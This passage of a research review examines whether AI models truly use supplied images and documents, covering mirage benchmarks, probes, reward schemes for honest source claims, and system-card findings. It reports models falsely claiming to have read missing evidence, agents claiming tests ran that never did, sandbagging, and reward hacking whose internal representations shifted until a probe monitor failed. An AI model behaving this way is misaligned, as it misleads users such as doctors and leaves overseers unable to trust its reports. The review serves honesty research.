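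Other evidence is mixed. GPT-5 mini judged that 98% of the mirages on VQA-RAD came from questions that need the image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. Yet training separate probes on questions that do and don't need the image did not improve performance. The researchers present the two kinds as a hypothesis, which they could test by changing the internal states and seeing whether the answers change.

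The labels are the larger problem. An answer that stays the same without the image may still have come from the image, as in the Berlin example. The other label is also doubtful, because a model that flags a missing image may still ignore an image that is present. The model might even have produced both replies in a matched pair the same way, and the labels might differ only because one phrasing led it to detect that the image was missing.

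### Probes for documents

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoid most of this problem by giving the model only one possible source. They check whether the model can name a person, place or other entity mentioned in a Wikipedia passage without seeing the passage. If it can, they delete every mention of the name from the passage, so the model has to recall it. If it can't, they leave the name in, so the model has to read it. The model then completes a sentence with the name, and they label the answer by the source that was available.

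For three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a linear probe that combined all the layers reached an F1 score of 0.91–0.92 at the first token of the completion. Classifiers that saw only the passage scored 0.65–0.68. Without further training, the probe was right at least 92% of the time on two other datasets, but that test was fairly easy because one dataset supplied a passage containing the answer and the other supplied no passage.

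In the training examples, the answer was always in the prompt when the label was "context" and never when it was "memory", so the probe could learn the shortcut of detecting whether the answer appears in the prompt. When Brink and colleagues inserted the answer into an unrelated passage, the probe's score fell to 0.72. The probe had therefore learned more than the shortcut, but it seems to have relied partly on it.

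This matters most when the model could have used either source. In these cases, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. Brink and colleagues conclude that models tend to use the context when either source is enough, but a probe that partly detects the answer in the prompt would give a similar result. Developers most need a probe for these answers, which have no labels.

Other probes for documents answer neighbouring questions:

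- Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compare a model's hidden states with and without a passage to detect whether the passage was in its training data. The AUROC was 0.71–0.95 across nine models, but the signal disappeared on one of the benchmarks. A model that has been trained on a passage could recite it from memory, but may still read it from the prompt, and the researchers stress that their method doesn't identify the source of a particular answer.
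- *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) describes a probe that detects whether retrieved documents are sufficient, insufficient or contradictory. This could tell a model when to abstain, but a model can receive sufficient evidence and still ignore it.

### Where context and memory compete

Researchers can also change a model's hidden states and see whether its answer changes, which gives causal evidence that a probe alone can't provide.

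Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, gave models prompts that contradict what they know, such as a statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo. The question then identifies the building by name or shows a picture of it. The researchers used only facts the model could recall from both the name and the picture. When asked which country a building is in, Gemma-3-12B answered from memory 2% of the time when it got the name and 83% of the time when it got the picture. The gap varied widely between models and kinds of question, and was small or absent for Gemma-3-27B.

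Three experiments on smaller models suggest why:

1. Early and middle layers normally add remembered facts to the representation of the building. When the researchers switched off the components that do this, answers about pictures moved toward the context, while answers about names changed much less.
2. When the researchers stopped the building's name from drawing on the contradicting statement, the model moved back toward its memory. Restoring the fact-adding components to their normal state largely cancelled this shift. With a name, then, the context seems to work by suppressing recall.
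3. A picture takes more layers to recognise, so the suppression may come too late. The researchers copied the picture's representation from a late layer back into the first layer, which gave the model a recognised building from the start. Answers from memory then fell to near the rate for names.

Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably close the gap. A search agent that looks up a building from a photo could therefore retrieve the right page and still answer from memory.

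These experiments explain average behaviour and don't provide a detector for single answers. A detector that monitored *attention heads*, the components that move information between tokens, could be unreliable. Some heads mainly carry information from the context and others mainly carry memories, but *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* notes that a head's main function isn't its only one. According to earlier work cited in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), heads can even switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

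### Using a probe in training

A probe needs access to the model's hidden states, which companies rarely give to outsiders. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque et al., 2026) avoids this need by using a separate image encoder to check whether the image matches the question. Withholding answers that failed the check cut mirage rates from 57–75% to 7.5%. But when the image does match, the check doesn't show whether the model used it.

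Developers can access their own models' states, but they need a separate probe for each model. Brink and colleagues warn that retraining a model often requires retraining its probe, and reinforcement learning changes the model at every step.

Another drawback of BICR is that it reads the hidden state before the answer begins, so every answer in a GRPO group gets the same confidence. If a developer added that confidence to the reward, subtracting the group's average would cancel it out. A probe used in a GRPO reward has to read states from the answer itself, as Ben-Levi and colleagues' probes do.

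Black images are also an unnatural contrast. A probe can satisfy BICR's ranking loss by learning what the hidden state for a black image looks like, though BICR's better results on real images suggest that its probe also learned something more useful. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that black images worked better than white, noisy, blurred or scrambled ones, but they did not train with a different natural image. That would be a harder contrast, because the probe could not satisfy the loss by detecting an unnatural image.

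The greatest risk comes from rewarding a model for scoring well on the probe. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models lost reward when a probe detected that they were exploiting flaws in their training task, but most of them exploited the flaws anyway. At first they did so in ways that the probe had missed from the start. Later, their internal representations shifted so that the probe no longer worked properly. The penalty alone caused this, as the models had no direct access to the probe.

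A probe for evidence use could fail in the same way. The model might keep guessing while its hidden states come to resemble those of a model that reads the letter. A developer could check for this by changing the dose in some letters and seeing whether the answers change to match, without using the results in the reward.

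## Honesty about where an answer came from

Counterfactual tests and probes can help find answers that a model produced without the evidence, but a judge still has to decide which of those answers deserve a lower score. Answering from general knowledge is often useful, so the judge should penalise such an answer only when it makes a false claim about its source, because that changes how far the user trusts it. Suppose a doctor asks for the dose in a clinic's letter that the model never received. If the model replies that it has no letter but that 5 mg is the usual dose, the doctor knows to call the clinic. If it replies "According to the letter, 5 mg", the doctor thinks the clinic has confirmed the dose.

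No model could follow a rule that banned all use of general knowledge. It needs general knowledge to understand the letter's abbreviations, and a doctor who asks whether the dose is safe wants the letter's figure judged against medical knowledge. A reply can honestly combine the two sources if the doctor can tell which parts came from the letter and which came from general knowledge.

The judge also has to count implied claims about where an answer came from. If the doctor asks what dose the letter gives and the model replies "5 mg", the doctor will assume the model got that dose from the letter.

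### What each reply deserves

The table shows one possible set of scores. The numbers are invented, and their order matters more than their size.

| What happened | Reply | Source claim | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model read the dose in the letter | "The letter says 5 mg" | True | 1 if right, 0 if misread |
| No letter arrived | "No letter arrived" | True | 0.5 |
| No letter arrived | "No letter arrived, but 5 mg is usual" | True | About 0.5, depending on the field |
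| The letter arrived, but the model answered from general knowledge | "I did not take this from the letter, but 5 mg is usual" | True | 0.5 if right, 0 if wrong |
| No letter arrived, or the model didn't use it | "The letter says 5 mg" | False | −1, right or wrong |
| The letter gives the dose | "The letter gives no dose" | False | −0.5 |

Presenting a guessed dose as one read from the letter gets −1 even when the dose is right, because it misleads the doctor about the source. Falsely reporting that the dose is missing also misrepresents the source, but it does less harm because the doctor will probably look at the letter again.

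People disagree most about the labelled guess when the letter is missing. The case for strict abstention is strongest in medicine and law. A label can disappear when someone copies "5 mg" into a patient's record, and a lawyer who needs the wording of a contract gains little from knowing what such contracts usually say. A plausible guess may also make the reader less likely to look for the document. Elsewhere, a labelled guess often saves time at little risk, as when someone asks what an error message in a failed screenshot probably meant. A developer could score the labelled guess below 0.5 in medicine and law, and slightly above 0.5 elsewhere if it is right. Some methods for training models to abstain penalise any answer when evidence is missing, while others allow a labelled one.

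Honest labels must also pay when the judge can't detect every false claim. Let *g* be the chance that a guess is right, and *d* the chance that the judge detects a guess presented as a reading. The judge pays 1 for a right answer it accepts as a reading, ℓ for a right guess with an honest label, 0 for a wrong answer, and −k for a false claim it detects. Presenting the guess as a reading earns (1 − d)g − dk on average, and labelling it earns ℓg. Labelling therefore pays when

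d > g(1 − ℓ) / (g + k)

With g = 0.85, ℓ = 0.5 and k = 1, the judge needs to detect only 23% of the false claims. But if ℓ is too high, the model will label guesses instead of reading. In the earlier example, the contradiction test caught 90% of the answers that ignored the evidence and wrongly flagged 10% of those that used it. With that test, a model that reads with 90% accuracy scores 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.71, and labelled guesses score 0.85ℓ, so ℓ must be below about 0.83.

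### Knowing whether an answer is right

A model can be good at judging whether its answers are right and still be wrong about where they came from. Suppose it is asked for the dose in each of 100 letters, answers "5 mg" every time with 85% confidence without opening any of them, and is right 85 times. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated because it matches its accuracy, but any suggestion that the dose came from a letter is false.

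Much of the research on calibration in language models goes back to Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true (P(True)). They also trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question before proposing one (P(I Know)). Large models did fairly well at both. These are among the methods compared with BICR in the previous section. The models gave higher probabilities of knowing the answer when the prompt contained a relevant source. That is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the model then used the source.

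Developers now also test whether models decline when they don't know. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, the main measure of factual honesty is a net score:

net score = correct answers − incorrect answers

A model with 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones scores 40, and so does a model with 50 right, 10 wrong and 40 abstentions. Mythos 5 improved mainly by getting more answers right, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 improved mainly by abstaining when uncertain. Opus 4.8 had the lowest error rate on three of the four benchmarks among the Claude models compared. The models had no documents or search tools in these tests, so the scores don't measure whether a model accurately reports where its answers came from.

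Anthropic distinguishes these *factual hallucinations*, which it describes as a calibration problem, from *situational hallucinations*, which it describes as a self-awareness problem. In a situational hallucination, a model is wrong about its own situation, for example by responding to an attachment that nobody provided. But a model can recognise that a letter is attached and still guess the dose, so knowing what is in the prompt is also different from knowing why it gave an answer.

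### When the image or the tool is missing

*Introducing GPT-5* (OpenAI, August 2025) describes a test that removes the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. OpenAI reports that the older model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training aimed at this fault. OpenAI gave the model tasks it couldn't fully complete and rewarded it for admitting this. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access. Others had web browsing tools that were switched off or returned errors, or lacked an important input, such as the image a question was about. The table compares failure rates in four tests. In the first three, a failure is a response classified as deceptive. In AbstentionBench, whose questions can't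 be answered as posed, a failure is a response that doesn't abstain, and the rate is calculated from the published recall.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing charts | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Coding agents | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| AbstentionBench | 56% | 47% | 16% |

Failures fell by 64–90% on the first three tests, which resemble the training tasks, but by only 16% on AbstentionBench, where GPT-5 still failed to abstain on almost half of the unanswerable questions. This suggests the training taught the model to handle particular kinds of obstacle more than it taught a general habit of checking whether a question can be answered.

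That would help explain why GPT-5 did well here but poorly in Asadi and colleagues' mirage tests, whose short questions about things like X-rays and number plates may not have looked much like OpenAI's training tasks.

The set-ups differed too. Asadi and colleagues used the developers' APIs with no added instructions and ran some models with little or no reasoning, while OpenAI's figure is for the reasoning version of GPT-5. Asadi and colleagues found that models noticed missing images more often in consumer apps, perhaps because of extra safeguards, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to a request removed this advantage. OpenAI counted deceptive responses, while Asadi and colleagues counted every reply that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. To find out which difference matters most, someone would have to run GPT-5 on both sets of questions with the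 same settings and judge.

The wording of the request matters in later OpenAI models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, splits the missing-chart test by how strictly the prompt specifies the answer's format. A strict prompt might be "Only output an integer".

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing charts, strict format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing charts, lenient format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
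| Broken browsing tools | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Real conversations | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 followed the required format instead of abstaining when the two conflicted. This accounts for only part of the problem, because the failure rate also rose from 34% to 54% with lenient formats. These rates may not be comparable with GPT-5's 9%, because this time OpenAI measured whether the model attempted an answer.

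If a prompt accepts only an integer, the model can't report that the chart is missing without breaking the format. Most of Asadi and colleagues' benchmark prompts had a similar effect because they told the model that it must select exactly one answer. A developer who needs answers in a fixed format could include a code for missing evidence, so the model can follow the format and still be honest.

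### Why ordinary monitoring can miss these failures

GPT-5.2 did much worse than GPT-5.1 when charts were missing but much better in real conversations. Both results can hold because users seldom ask about an image that isn't there. If they did so in one conversation in 500 and the model answered anyway 54% of the time, that would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the overall deception rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports deception tests on conversations representative of ordinary traffic and gives no separate figure for missing images. Such tests can detect a broad decline in honesty, but not a rare failure with serious consequences.

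OpenAI's definition of deception leaves another gap. It counts a response as deceptive if it "misrepresents its internal reasoning or the actions it took", and OpenAI checks real conversations for this with monitors that read the model's reasoning. Such a monitor can catch a model that writes "I can't see the chart, so I'll guess" in its reasoning and then reports a reading. It is less likely to catch a mirage, because Asadi and colleagues found that the reasoning often describes the invented image too, so the response matches the reasoning even though both are false. A judge can penalise false source claims without establishing that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

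*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts that Anthropic uses to test missing tools and missing context separately. One set asks for work that needs tools the model doesn't have, such as reading a file or querying a database. The other refers to missing attachments or contains unfilled placeholders. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing tool or result in 84.8% of cases and the missing context in 93.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.5% and 91.8%. If both models answered 500 prompts of each kind, the difference on missing context is about ten prompts, which could be chance.

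These scores are much better than the mirage rates for earlier Claude models, but the prompts differ. Mythos Preview still responded to missing context as if it were there about one time in 16, which is a considerable problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the newer model is less likely than its predecessors to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. This result comes from an audit in which another model holds simulated conversations with Claude, so it can't be compared directly with results from the fixed sets of prompts.

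Agents also make false claims about the evidence behind their own work. Anthropic's list of Mythos 5's shortcomings includes a case where the model said it had tested some work end to end when it hadn't, and another where it concluded, based on a test it never ran, that it had found a security problem. Such claims are easier to check than a claim to have read an X-ray, because the log shows whether the test ran.

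### When the image is there but can't answer the question

Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MoHoBench*, tested whether models recognise that an image they do have can't settle a question. Their benchmark contains 12,158 questions about 2,334 images, in four categories:

| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needs outside context | 3,122 | Why elephants have gathered by the water |
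| False premise | 2,623 | A question about a blizzard that isn't in the picture |
| Subjective or philosophical | 3,983 | Whether a scene evokes the connection between all living things |
| Vague | 2,430 | A question about "the thing", with nothing to show which thing |

Across 28 models, the average refusal rate was 21.3%. Llama-3.2-90B had the highest rate, 55.3%, and QVQ-72B the lowest, 7.4%, though the two are similar in size. A judge model also rated how well each refusal was explained and how helpful each response was. Llama-3.2-90B scored lowest on both, so a model that refuses often isn't necessarily good at telling users what is missing. In a check of 105 images, people agreed with the judge models 91% of the time.

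The low average partly reflects how Zhu and colleagues chose the questions. They gave five strong models a larger set and kept only the questions that at least three tried to answer. As with B-Clean, choosing questions that models failed makes later scores look worse.

Refusing is also a poor measure of honesty for some of these questions. A model that calls a scene moving has not made a false claim about the image. If it replies that the elephants are probably there to drink, although the picture doesn't show why, it has given a useful, labelled guess. The questions with false premises come closest to testing claims about where an answer came from, because a model that describes the blizzard reports something the image doesn't contain. A better score for the whole benchmark would count false statements about the image but not penalize labelled guesses.

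### Whether models report their real reasons

Missing-input tests are fairly easy to score because the tester knows the model had no evidence. When evidence is present, the tester needs to know whether the model can correctly report what influenced its answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions to test whether models disclose what influenced their answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Training with rewards for correct answers raised the rate of disclosure at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one benchmark and 20% on another.

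This experiment detects influence that a model conceals. A model that guesses a dose and attributes it to the letter instead claims an influence that didn't exist. GPT-5 mini often did this in Zhou and colleagues' tests, so a judge that accepted its statements would learn little about which sources influenced its answers.

Comparing the model's account with its answers can also go wrong, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.2. In one test, researchers added a hint to the prompt. A monitor read the model's reasoning to check whether it had used the hint, and a separate grader decided whether the final answer had changed. In a section added to the system card in April 2026, OpenAI reports many cases in which the reasoning openly referred to the hint and seemed to use it, but the grader found no effect on the answer. The test counted these as errors by the monitor. OpenAI suspects that the hint often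 influenced the reasoning without visibly changing the result, though it can't rule out that the model overstated the hint's role.

The opposite happened in tests of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. In some runs, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it should not use a hint, but it was more likely to choose a wrong answer when the hint was present. Only comparing many runs could reveal this, because no single run showed signs of it.

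To check a claim such as "I read it in the letter", a judge therefore needs the results of repeated contradiction tests.

### Training models to confess

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), OpenAI researchers also trained a version of GPT-5 to write a separate report after its answer, when asked, on whether it had followed its instructions. A judge scored this confession only for honesty. The score did not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting that it had cheated or made something up.

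In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model both misbehaved and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. That figure would mean it confessed 90% of the time if it misbehaved in 44% of cases, but only 50% of the time if it misbehaved in 8.8%. The researchers attribute most of the failures to confusion rather than deliberate concealment. This matters for claims about sources because a model can't confess to guessing an answer such as "5 mg" if it can't identify how it produced that answer.

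Confessions also create a dilemma for developers who want fewer guesses. Lowering an answer's score because of a confession gives the model a reason to stop confessing. Without that penalty, though, the model can keep presenting guesses as readings and admit it afterwards, in a report the doctor may never see. One option is to use confessions only for monitoring, to find the kinds of question on which the model guesses, and then change the training questions or add counterfactual tests for those kinds.

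A judge can't tell from the text alone whether a confession about the use of evidence is true. The training labels would have to come from runs with altered evidence, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. Otherwise, the model would learn to write confessions that sound honest to the judge.

### Checking source claims by audit

A developer only has to test claims about an answer's source that would get the model more reward, such as "I read it in the letter". If an answer labeled as a guess gets less reward than one the judge accepts as read from the evidence, a model has little to gain by falsely saying it guessed, so the judge can usually accept that label.

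The earlier formula gives the share of those claims that need testing. Suppose the contradiction test detects 90% of false claims and the developer applies it to a random share *q* of the answers presented as readings. The chance of detecting a false claim is then 0.9*q*. With a penalty of 1, that chance has to exceed 23%, so the developer would need to test about 26% of these answers. With a penalty of 9, testing about 5% would be enough.

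Rare, large penalties make training less stable, and an honest model whose answer is wrongly flagged receives a penalty nine times as large. The calculation assumes that the model can distinguish reading from guessing. If it can't, the penalty may teach it to label everything as a guess. The developer should check for this by measuring how often answers that follow an altered letter are still labeled as guesses.

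The same kind of check can run while a system is in use. Asadi and colleagues describe a system for heart images that sends its component models rephrased and counterfactual requests and compares their answers with their output in mirage mode. They report that this reduced the system's mirage rate to zero without lowering its diagnostic accuracy, although the components still produced mirages on their own.

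### What developers ask of their models

Both Anthropic and OpenAI reward honesty about missing information. Anthropic trains Claude to answer when it is confident, to decline when it isn't, and to avoid inventing facts or sources. Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic intends the model to have, also shapes its training. Anthropic's tests of how well a model follows the constitution score whether it is truthful and calibrated, and whether it takes the downsides of caution into account. These aims fit a labelled guess better than strict abstention, at least where a guess could help the user.

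In that test, Claude Opus 4.7 conducts about 1,000 conversations with the model under test and scores them from −3 to +3. Mythos 5 did best or tied for best on all 15 measures. But these scores come from reading conversations, so they can't show whether the model used an attachment it received.

Honesty about sources can also conflict with other instructions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than recent models to assert something it knows is false when a company instructs it to and it judges the harm to be low. If a company told such a model to present every answer as coming from company records, the model might do so even when it answered an ordinary product question from memory.

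A model used in medicine needs to ask for missing information as well as admit that it is missing. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 scored higher overall than GPT-5.2 on criteria agreed by physicians (96.6% compared with 94.5%), but it asked for much less context and was worse at seeking information that might be missing.
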